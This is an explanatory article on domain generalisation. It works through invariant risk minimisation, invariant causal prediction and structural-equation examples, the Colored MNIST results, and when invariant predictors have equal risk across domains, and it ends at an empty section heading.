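# Invariant risk minimisation and the causal assumptions behind guarantees for unseen domains

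## Domains, losses and structural equations

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source that contributed no training data. The sources, called domains or environments, might be hospitals, cameras, countries or people with different handwriting. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah et al., 2022) describes the related problem of domain adaptation, in which the developer has some unlabelled examples from the new source and can adjust the model to them. In domain generalisation, the developer has no examples from the new source. Two bodies of theory still offer guarantees, one based on causal inference and the other on statistical learning theory, and they differ in what the developer has to know beforehand.

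The usual illustration is an image classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. The classifier reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it has learned to label green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe the example this way in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which introduced the best-known causal method for this problem.

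The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger labelled a photograph of cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. The main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier had an error of 19.06% at the locations it was trained on and 41.04% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error was still more than twice as high at new locations, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation.

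Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of cows on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. Pooling equal numbers of cows from each country gives a set in which 85% stand on grass. Training lowers the average loss over this set, so it gives weight to any feature that helps, whatever the reason it helps. It picks up the landscape because green is easy to detect and usually predicts the label correctly. The change from 80% to 90% was evidence that green is unreliable, since the shape of a cow presumably did not change between countries. Pooling discards that evidence because it no longer records which country each photograph came from.

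Newer models still rely on backgrounds to identify objects. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that were progressively less related to them. Accuracy fell in all 35 vision models they tried, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs. With the object removed, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two widely used vision-language models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on telling waterbirds from landbirds without further training. Average accuracy was 74.5% for CLIP and 72.4% for SigLIP 2. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was about 51% for both, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

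General-purpose assistants are not exempt either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found that OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions about images correctly, and 50% when the image contained a misleading cue such as an umbrella on a sunny day. (They kept only cues that had cost at least one of three other models 30 points of accuracy. The gap therefore measures how bad a misleading cue can be, and not how often one turns up.)

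### Risk on average and risk at worst

A domain $e$ is a joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Given a loss function $\ell$, which scores a single prediction against the true label, the risk of a model $f$ in that domain is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Suppose a developer has $n$ training domains with $m$ examples from each. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary procedure of pooling everything, ignoring which domain an example came from, and choosing from a class of models $\mathcal F$ the one with the lowest average loss:

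$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big).$$

That is what produced the grass detector. But what the developer wants is low risk in domains outside the training set, and there are two common ways to make this precise. The average-case risk is the expected risk on a domain drawn at random from some distribution $Q$ over domains. The worst-case risk is the largest risk over all domains in a stated set $\mathcal E$:

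$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\big],\qquad R_{\max}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E}R^e(f).$$

Average-case and worst-case risk can rank the same models differently. Suppose a grass detector errs on 5% of pictures in nineteen of twenty domains and on 90% in the twentieth, a beach. Its average-case risk is 9.25%. A shape detector that errs on 15% of pictures in every domain has a higher average-case risk but a much lower worst-case risk. The grass detector is probably the better choice for sorting holiday photographs, and the shape detector for a braking system used on rural roads.

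This choice separates the two schools. Average-case analysis uses a sampling model in which a domain is drawn from $Q$ and examples are then drawn from that domain. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this model to Jonathan Baxter's work of the late 1990s and apply it to blood analysis, with each patient as a domain. Patients differ but come from one population, so a laboratory that has labelled cells from many past patients has a sample of that population. Domains can then be treated like single examples in ordinary learning theory, and error can be bounded in a similar way, in terms of the complexity of the model class. Wang, Bai and colleagues still start from this set-up in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026).

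Worst-case analysis has mostly come from causal inference. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), who take the complexity approach, note in *Finding lost DG* that causal results make stronger claims about the problems they address but hold only where the assumed causal structure is right. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) give the standard objections to average-case and worst-case objectives. A model that is good on average can be poor on large groups of domains, while optimising for the worst domain tends to give overcautious models that guard against unlikely outcomes. They propose an intermediate objective, which minimises the level that the risk on a new domain stays under with a chosen probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ recovers the worst case.

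An average-case theorem needs $Q$ to exist, but we don't have to specify it, because the training domains are a sample from it. A worst-case theorem can't rely on a sample in this way, so we have to specify the set $\mathcal E$, including domains nobody has observed, and we use structural equations to do so.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model (SEM) gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, with all the noise terms independent of one another. Arjovsky and colleagues use a small one that will serve as the running example:

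$$
\begin{aligned}
X_1 &\leftarrow N_1, & N_1&\sim\mathcal N(0,s),\\
Y &\leftarrow X_1+N_Y, & N_Y&\sim\mathcal N(0,s),\\
X_2 &\leftarrow Y+N_2, & N_2&\sim\mathcal N(0,1).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathcal N(0,s)$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The arrows are assignments, as in a computer program, executed in the order $X_1$, $Y$, $X_2$. The causal parents of a variable are the variables on the right-hand side of its equation, so the only causal parent of $Y$ is $X_1$. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$.

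The two training domains have $s=10$ and $s=20$. In both, $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much better than $X_1$ does, because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance only 1, while $X_1$ differs by noise of variance 10 or 20. ERM therefore relies mainly on $X_2$. In the photograph example, $X_1$ corresponds to the animal's shape and $X_2$ to the grass.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged, and each intervention produces a new domain. Moving from $s=10$ to $s=20$ is an intervention on the noise in the first two equations. A more drastic intervention replaces the third equation with a constant, say $X_2\leftarrow 5$. This does not affect $X_1$ or $Y$, because $X_2$ does not appear in their equations, but $X_2$ no longer carries any information about $Y$. In the original domain with $s=10$, *observing* $X_2=5$ means that $Y$ is very likely within two or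 three units of 5. After an intervention *sets* $X_2$ to 5, $Y$ still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) make the same distinction with storks in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. The number of storks in a region may help to predict its birth rate, but importing storks would not raise it.

The error grows with the constant assigned to $X_2$. If $X_2\leftarrow 10^6$, a predictor that gives $X_2$ a weight of only 0.01 is off by about 10,000. The constant can be arbitrarily large, so any non-zero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case risk infinite. If we instead set $X_1\leftarrow 5$, the second equation still holds, so $Y$ moves to around 5 and the rule "predict $Y$ by $X_1$" is as accurate as before.

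Some interventions have to be excluded, because nothing learned from the training domains would help if one could replace the second equation by $Y\leftarrow -X_1+N_Y$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore admit an intervention only if the causal graph remains free of cycles, the mean of $Y$ given its causal parents stays the same, and the variance of $Y$ given its parents stays within a finite range. Three equations and three conditions thus describe an infinite set $\mathcal E$, which includes the beach domain. However, the equations and conditions have to be true of the problem at hand, and neither training domain in the example contains any intervention on the equation for $X_2$ that could test them.

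Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes between domains, but the distribution of the label given the input does not. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that we should expect this when the inputs cause the label, because a change in a mechanism's inputs is no reason to expect the mechanism itself to change.

In an *anticausal problem*, the label causes the inputs. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. When some labels become more common in such a problem, the distribution of the label given the input generally changes.

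The running example has a bit of both, with one cause and one effect among its inputs. (Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is almost covariate shift. It falls short because the noise around $X_1$ also differs between the training domains.)

### What has to stay fixed

The rule "use the causes, drop the effects" is incomplete, as an example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows. The label in this example depends on ten binary causes and is flipped at random 20% of the time. A variable $W$ records whether the flip happened, almost without error in the two training domains but no better than chance in the new one. Another variable, $Z$, is an effect of the label. In every domain, it copies the label nine times out of ten and copies $W$ otherwise.

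| Predictor uses | Error in the training domains | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| the ten causes and $W$ | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| the ten causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% and 5% | 4% |

Choosing the predictor with the lowest training error leads to the collapse, as with the cows. The causal predictor's error stays at 20%. But the effect $Z$ predicts best in the new domain, because its equation happens not to change in this example. Training errors of 1% and 4% look much like errors of 3% and 5%, so we need to know which equations stay fixed to tell the two predictors apart.

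No guarantee for unseen domains is possible without some knowledge of how domains may differ. If two possible new domains have the same inputs but opposite yes-or-no labels, a classifier that errs on a fraction $p$ of cases in the first errs on $1-p$ in the second. Its worst-case error is therefore at least one half, however much training data it had. Eastwood and colleagues call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ. Wang and colleagues, who study the average case, also describe unrestricted domain generalisation as infeasible, and require every domain to be close to a common reference distribution.

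*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a negative result for unrestricted domains, but shows that learning is possible with enough training domains when the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose covariance differs between domains only by a scaling factor.

Both schools rely on an assumption to guarantee anything about an unseen domain. One assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, and the other assumes that certain structural equations stay the same whatever else changes.

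## The invariance view and invariant risk minimisation

If the equation for the label stays the same in every domain, so does the relation between the label and its causal parents. Researchers who take the invariance view reason in reverse, looking for relations that stay the same across the training domains and treating them as candidates for the causal relation. They expect these relations to hold in unseen domains too.

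Invariant risk minimisation needs the domain labels that pooling discards, and some datasets don't include them. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits collected from different writers under different conditions. Its compilers mixed the writers so that the training and test data would look alike. Bottou (2020) said "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" in a talk on the same work, *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*.

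### Testing subsets of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. They assume that the label is a linear function of its causal parents plus noise, with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every domain. The inputs may change in any way, and the user does not need to know which variables an intervention affected.

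The procedure goes through every subset $S$ of the $d$ input variables, including the empty set. For each subset, it regresses the label on $S$ and tests whether the coefficients agree across domains and whether the residuals (the actual labels minus the predictions) have the same distribution in each domain. The quicker of two versions fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares the residuals' means between domains with a t-test and their variances with an F-test. A subset passes if the tests do not reject agreement at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%. The output $\hat S$ is the set of variables that appear in every subset that passed.

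If $S^*$ is the set of causal parents, then

$$P\big(\hat S\subseteq S^*\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is short. $S^*$ passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it passes, the intersection contains only members of $S^*$, so the procedure selects no false causes. This holds for any set of domains, however few or similar. But if the domains are too alike, the empty set also passes and the procedure selects nothing.

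One of the paper's examples uses gene-knockout experiments. The first domain contains ordinary measurements of gene activity, and the second contains measurements taken after researchers disabled various other genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the second domain, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. The difference between the domains was no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of another gene, YPL273W. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause of YMR321C, and the procedure returns it unless some set of predictors without it also passes.

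The method does not carry over to photographs. Its variables must be possible causes, and a pixel isn't one, because the same cow covers different pixels if the photographer steps to the left. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the causal relations to hold between the things in front of the camera. A model would have to compute those from many pixels at once, which it can't do by keeping some pixels and dropping others.

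Testing every subset is also infeasible, because there are $2^d$ of them, or about $10^{236}$ for a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this number. Assuming that the label has at most $k$ parents cuts it to the order of $d^k$, and a preliminary regression can discard variables that do not help to predict the label.

An efficient general method for finding invariant sets of variables is unlikely to exist. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest version of the problem, with two domains and linear relations. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset of variables has regression coefficients that agree in both domains and are not all zero. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that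 grows only polynomially with the number of variables. This holds even when the algorithm receives the exact covariances, so more data would not help.

### The regressions in the running example

In the three-equation example, $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $s$ (10 or 20) and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction from both is an average that weights each input by the inverse of its noise variance:

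$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{s+1}\,X_1+\frac{s}{s+1}\,X_2 .$$

| Inputs used | Coefficients at $s=10$ | Coefficients at $s=20$ | Risk (mean squared error) in the two domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both domains. It is also the causal rule, since 1 is the coefficient of $X_1$ in the equation for $Y$. (Its risk differs between the domains, so an invariant predictor need not be an equal-risk predictor.)

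Invariant causal prediction does not find this rule. It requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every domain, but the causal rule's residuals have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. With enough data, it rejects every subset. With less data, the result may be worse, because the residual variances of the two regressions that use $X_2$ differ by less than 5% between domains, so these subsets come much closer to passing than the true one.

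ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains gives coefficients of 1/16 and 15/16. This rule can do worse than the causal rule even under a much milder change than setting $X_2$ to a huge constant. If $s$ falls to 0.1, ERM's rule has a risk of about 0.88, nearly all of it from the noise in $X_2$, while the causal rule has a risk of 0.1.

In the training domains, the causal rule's risk is more than ten times that of ERM. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that a model classifying cows and camels without using the background is less accurate than it could be in every new domain where the background still matches the animal more than half the time.

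**Robust optimisation** is a natural second attempt. It minimises the largest risk over the training domains, usually after subtracting a baseline $r_e$ so that a noisy domain does not dominate:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e}\ \big(R^e(f)-r_e\big).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks with nonnegative weights. In the example, the risk of any fixed linear rule is a linear function of $s$. Weighting the two domains is therefore the same as training on one domain with $s$ between 10 and 20, so the coefficient of $X_2$ is between 10/11 and 20/21 whatever the baselines. With no baselines, the noisier domain is always the worst, so the coefficients are 1/21 for $X_1$ and 20/21 for $X_2$, which puts even more weight on $X_2$ than ERM does.

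Bottou describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Robust optimisation protects against mixtures of the training domains with positive weights. But search queries such as "back to school" lose popularity day after day, and tomorrow's share may be lower than any on record. To reach it, we have to continue the trend by giving some past days a negative weight. In the running example, a domain with $s=0$ corresponds to twice the first domain minus the second. If a rule's gradient is zero in each training domain, it is also zero in every weighted combination of them, including those with negative weights.

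**Matching feature distributions**, a technique from domain adaptation, looks for a representation of the inputs that has the same distribution in every domain, so that a classifier built on it cannot tell the domains apart. In the example, the variance of $X_1$ doubles from one domain to the other, so this method rejects $X_1$, the one feature worth keeping. The only linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the same variance in both domains is the one that is always zero.

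Changes in the proportion of labels cause similar trouble. Suppose half the labels are positive in one domain and nine tenths in another. A perfect classifier for the first domain predicts "positive" half the time. Matched features force it to do so in the second domain as well, where it can then be right on at most 60% of cases. (Arjovsky and colleagues give a ceiling of 20% for this example, which seems to be a slip.)

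A refined version matches the distribution of the features across domains separately for each value of the label. In this example, the distribution of $X_2$ given $Y$ is the same in both training domains, while that of $X_1$ given $Y$ is not, so the method would wrongly keep the effect, $X_2$, and discard the cause, $X_1$.

### The invariant predictor and the IRM objective

What does stay the same is the best prediction of $Y$ given $X_1$. IRM makes this the definition of invariance. Split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for regression as well.) The combination $w\circ\Phi$ is an **invariant predictor** across a set of domains if the same $w$ is optimal in all of them, given $\Phi$:

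$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\ R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every domain } e .$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for regression and classification, the optimal classifier is the conditional mean of the label. The definition then requires $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ to be the same in every domain where the feature value $h$ occurs. In the cow example, the animal's shape should meet this condition, but the background does not.

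This condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, because the noise around the prediction may change between environments. It is also more general, because $\Phi$ can be any function of the inputs, such as a neural network, and not only a selection of variables.

Invariance alone is not enough. A representation that discards everything leaves only a constant to predict, and in the running example the best constant is 0 in both domains. That rule is invariant and useless. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk on the training domains:

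$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Phi,\,w}\quad & \sum_{e=1}^{n} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for } e=1,\dots,n .
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a bi-level problem because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Solving it directly would require refitting a classifier in all $n$ domains after every small change to $\Phi$, to check whether a single $w$ is still optimal in each. That is impractical for a neural network whose training involves many thousands of such changes.

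### From the objective to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in several steps. The first replaces the hard constraint by a penalty, so that ordinary gradient descent applies:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{n}\Big(R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e)\Big).$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in domain $e$, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to risk.

The obvious choice for $D$ is the distance between $w$ and the classifier that is optimal in the domain. For a linear classifier and squared error, least squares gives the latter explicitly:

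$$w^e_\Phi=\mathbb E\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big],\qquad D_{\text{dist}}=\lVert w-w^e_\Phi\rVert^2 .$$

The running example shows why this fails. Take the representation $\Phi=(X_1,\,cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious feature gets through, and the classifier $w=(1,0)$. The invariant answer is $c=0$. When $c$ is small but not zero, the optimal classifier undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature a huge coefficient, $\frac{s}{(s+1)c}$, and the penalty is

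$$D_{\text{dist}}=\Big(\frac{s}{s+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac1{c^2}\Big).$$

At $s=10$ and $c=0.01$, this is about 8,300. At exactly $c=0$, the second feature is always zero, so its coefficient has no effect and the penalty drops to 0. Everywhere else, the penalty falls as $c$ moves away from zero, so gradient descent would make the model rely more on $X_2$.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying it away leaves the normal equations, the linear equations that every least-squares solution satisfies, and the second attempt at a penalty measures by how much $w$ violates them:

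$$D_{\text{lin}}=\Big\lVert\, \mathbb E\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\,w-\mathbb E\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]\Big\rVert^2 .$$

It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2s^2$, which is $100c^2$ in one domain and $400c^2$ in the other. Both are smooth and convex in $c$, with their minimum at $c=0$.

A model can still lower its $D_{\text{lin}}$ penalty without becoming any more invariant. Multiplying the representation $\Phi$ by 0.001 and the classifier $w$ by 1,000 leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but reduces $D_{\text{lin}}$ by a factor of a million. Fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$ prevents this. In principle, this does not restrict which predictors the model can learn, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

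The fixed classifier can even be a single number, 1.0. For a linear predictor with coefficient vector $v$, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier optimal in every domain if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e .$$

This means that no domain's risk would fall if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. The gradient itself can be nonzero. At the causal rule $v=(1,0)$ it is $(0,-2s)$, so giving $X_2$ some weight would lower the risk even though rescaling the prediction would not.

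We can solve these conditions by hand in the example. For $v=(a,b)$ they become

$$b^2=s\,\big[(a+b)(1-a-b)+b(1-b)\big]\qquad\text{for } s=10 \text{ and } s=20 .$$

The left side does not depend on $s$, so both sides must be zero. That leaves $b=0$ and either $a=0$ or $a=1$. The first is the useless constant and the second is the causal rule, which has half the risk. Two domains are enough here. (The same paper has a theorem on how many domains suffice for linear problems in general.)

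The last step extends the penalty beyond squared error. With a single output and $w=1.0$, the violation of the normal equations is half the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. That derivative exists for any differentiable loss, so it can serve as the general penalty, and the result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{n}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big).$$

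$\Phi$ is now the whole model, and $w$ is a fixed dummy multiplier. For ERM's rule in the example, the derivative is about $+0.59$ at $s=10$ and $-0.59$ at $s=20$. The rule's predictions are slightly too large in the first domain and slightly too small in the second, and this disagreement raises the penalty.

The disagreement is small compared with the difference in risk, so $\lambda$ has to be large for the causal rule to score better than ERM's. In the example, it must exceed about 40. A sample program from Arjovsky and colleagues for the same equations multiplies the risk by 0.00001, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 100,000.

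Training estimates the derivative from small random batches. Squaring a noisy estimate would inflate the penalty, so the program computes the derivative on each half of the batch separately and multiplies the two results.

For neural networks, the final form is weaker than the constraint it replaces because it checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the risk. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictors could pass this check and also have low risk.

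### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the paper's best-known experiment, a neural network must tell the digits 0 to 4 (label 0) from the digits 5 to 9 (label 1). Colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in training, but its relationship to the label reverses in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues first flipped each label at random with probability 25%, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that red went with label 1 and green with label 0 for 80% of images in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain.

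In the pooled training data, colour thus predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. A model that minimises training error should therefore follow colour when the two conflict. The evidence against relying on colour is that its accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between the training domains, while shape's stays at 75%.

The IRMv1 penalty detects this through the model's confidence. A classifier that uses only colour learns from the pooled data to be 85% confident. This is too high for the first domain and too low for the second, so scaling its outputs down would lower the loss in the first, and scaling them up would lower it in the second. A classifier that uses only shape learns to be 75% confident, which is right in both.

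| Model | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The first three rows are means and standard deviations over ten runs. ERM does far worse than guessing in the test domain, as any model that follows colour would. Its training accuracy is higher than the 85% that any rule could reach on fresh images from those domains, so it presumably memorised some of the flipped labels as well. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training and 49.8 points higher in the test domain. The greyscale model is an oracle, because its makers removed the colour by hand. IRM came within about six points of it without any information about which feature was spurious.

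This is good evidence that the penalty can work in a neural network, but weak evidence about ordinary data. The designers made the spurious feature more predictive than the real one and then reversed its relationship to the label, which is about the most favourable case for invariance. They also point out that matching feature distributions separately for each label could in principle do equally well here, because the mix of digits and of labels is the same in all three domains. IRM's model was not perfectly invariant either, since the true frequency of the labels still differed between domains at its most confident predictions.

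A second experiment enlarged the three-equation example to ten causes and ten effects. In some versions a hidden variable influenced everything, or the model received only scrambled mixtures of the inputs. With 1,000 samples and three training domains, IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction was again conservative, rejecting most of the variables, so its errors were small on the effects and large on the causes.

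### Invariance as a mark of truth

David Lopez-Paz, who wrote the IRM paper with three co-authors, now makes a much broader case for invariance. His book *The Invariance Principle* (2026) condenses that case into the advice to "frame your problem so its answer matches across circumstances". *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) applies the argument to language models, which learn by making their training text as probable as possible.

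The essay argues that probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, as when somebody wins a lottery. And if the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" appeared often enough in the training text, a model would consider it probable, correctly by its own standard. We would believe it only if newspapers, encyclopaedias, teachers and friends all agreed. On this view, we recognise truth by what stays the same across many distributions, whereas probability is a property of only one.

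The philosophical support comes mainly from Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not, so the interval is more plausibly real. Lopez-Paz also draws on structural realism, the view that later theories keep the equations of a good theory even when they discard its objects. Fresnel derived his equations for reflected light by assuming an ether that physicists later abandoned, but the same equations follow from Maxwell's theory. IRM fits Nozick's definition if we treat the domains as the transformations and the shared classifier as what stays invariant under them.

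It is hard to say which transformations are "admissible". Lopez-Paz grants that nobody can list the right ones in advance and that, for Nozick, science discovers them along with the facts. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to name the set of domains beforehand. The Berlin example has the same weakness, because if every encyclopaedia copied an error from the same source, the error would be invariant across them.

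Lopez-Paz also concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM has been limited, and attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and to how little a single label reveals about how a model arrived at it. Language models produce chains of reasoning, which might reveal more. Lopez-Paz therefore sketches a procedure in which a model lists perspectives that could change the answer to a question, answers from each one, and keeps only what the answers share. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should abstain.

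This proposal has not been tested experimentally. Lopez-Paz notes that perspectives generated by a single model are not independent, so they cannot expose an error repeated throughout its training text.

The main objection the essay considers is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that with enough data, the training data would include every correlation in every kind of domain, so nobody would need a separate principle of invariance. Lopez-Paz answers that the world keeps producing new domains. That is true, but it answers the objection only if the new domains differ from the old ones in ways that a large sample of old ones would not show.

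## When a model has the same loss in every domain

IRM looks for a classifier that is optimal in every domain, given its features, but such a classifier can still be much more accurate in one domain than in another. In the running example, the causal rule has a risk of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know what error rate to expect, and it can't work that out from optimality alone.

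Papers on invariance use the word for three different properties of a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it:

| Property | What is the same in every domain |
|---|---|
| Invariant label distribution | $P^e(Y\mid \Phi(X)=h)$, for every feature value $h$ |
| Invariant predictor | the classifier with the lowest risk, given $\Phi$ |
| Equal risk | the number $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ |

An invariant label distribution implies an invariant predictor, because the best prediction for a feature value depends only on the distribution of labels at that value. The converse fails in regression, where labels can have the same mean in two domains but scatter more widely in one of them. For yes-or-no labels with squared error or cross-entropy, the two properties are equivalent, because the probability of "yes" is the mean and also determines the whole distribution.

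Risk can differ between domains even when the distribution of the label given its cause is the same in all of them. Suppose the label's noise grows with its cause, so that $Y\leftarrow X_1+X_1\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ is then the same in every domain, and the best prediction is always $X_1$. But the risk is the mean of $X_1^2$, which is 10 in the first training domain and 20 in the second, because large values of $X_1$ are more common in the second and make the label harder to predict.

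### Valid interventions and the losses in the example

Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if the causal graph has no cycles, the mean of the label given its causal parents is unchanged, and the variance around that mean is bounded. They let the label's noise vary because noise levels differ in real problems and do not affect the best prediction rule.

For squared error, the second condition is exactly what makes the causal rule an invariant predictor, since the best prediction is the conditional mean. None of the three conditions fixes the risk. If $\text{Pa}(Y)$ stands for the causal parents, the causal rule's risk in domain $e$ is

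$$R^e=\mathbb E^e\big[\text{Var}^e(Y\mid \text{Pa}(Y))\big],$$

and the third condition only keeps this number finite. In the running example it is the variance of $N_Y$, hence the 10 and the 20.

By contrast, the rule "predict $Y$ by $X_2$" is an equal-risk predictor but not an invariant one. Its error is just the noise $N_2$, so its risk is exactly 1 in both training domains, which is a tenth of the causal rule's risk in one domain and a twentieth in the other. It isn't invariant because the best coefficient for $X_2$ differs between the domains. Its risk stays at 1 only while the equation for $X_2$ stays the same.

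The next table starts from the domain with $s=10$ and makes one change at a time. The variance of the label's noise stays at 10 in every row except the last.

| Change | Risk of "predict $X_1$" | Risk of "predict $X_2$" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 1 |
| variance of $N_1$ raised to 20 | 10 | 1 |
| $X_1\leftarrow 5$ | 10 | 1 |
| variance of $N_2$ raised to 100 | 10 | 100 |
| $X_2\leftarrow 5$ | 10 | 45 |
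| $X_2\leftarrow -Y+N_2$ | 10 | 81 |
| variance of $N_Y$ raised to 20 | 20 | 1 |

The error of the causal rule is $Y-X_1=N_Y$ whatever happens to the two inputs, so no intervention on them can change its risk.

For squared error, then, an invariant predictor has equal risk if the noise around it is constant:

$$\text{Var}^e(Y\mid \Phi(X)=h)=\xi^2\quad\text{for every domain } e \text{ and every feature value } h.$$

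The condition is also necessary if the set of domains includes interventions that fix the causes at any chosen value. Fixing them at $h$ produces a domain whose risk is the variance at $h$, so two values with different variances give two domains with different risks.

So the noise has to be constant both across domains and across inputs. In the original example it varies across domains, and in the version with noise $X_1\varepsilon$ it varies across inputs. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) call constancy across inputs "homoskedasticity" and constancy across domains "domain-homoskedasticity" in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

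The condition is demanding for yes-or-no labels. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, so keeping the variance constant limits $p$ to two values, some $q$ and $1-q$. This means every example has to be equally hard. Colored MNIST meets the condition because its makers flipped every label with the same probability of 25%, but photographs of animals probably would not if some animals were in plain view and others were half hidden behind a tree.

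### When the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk

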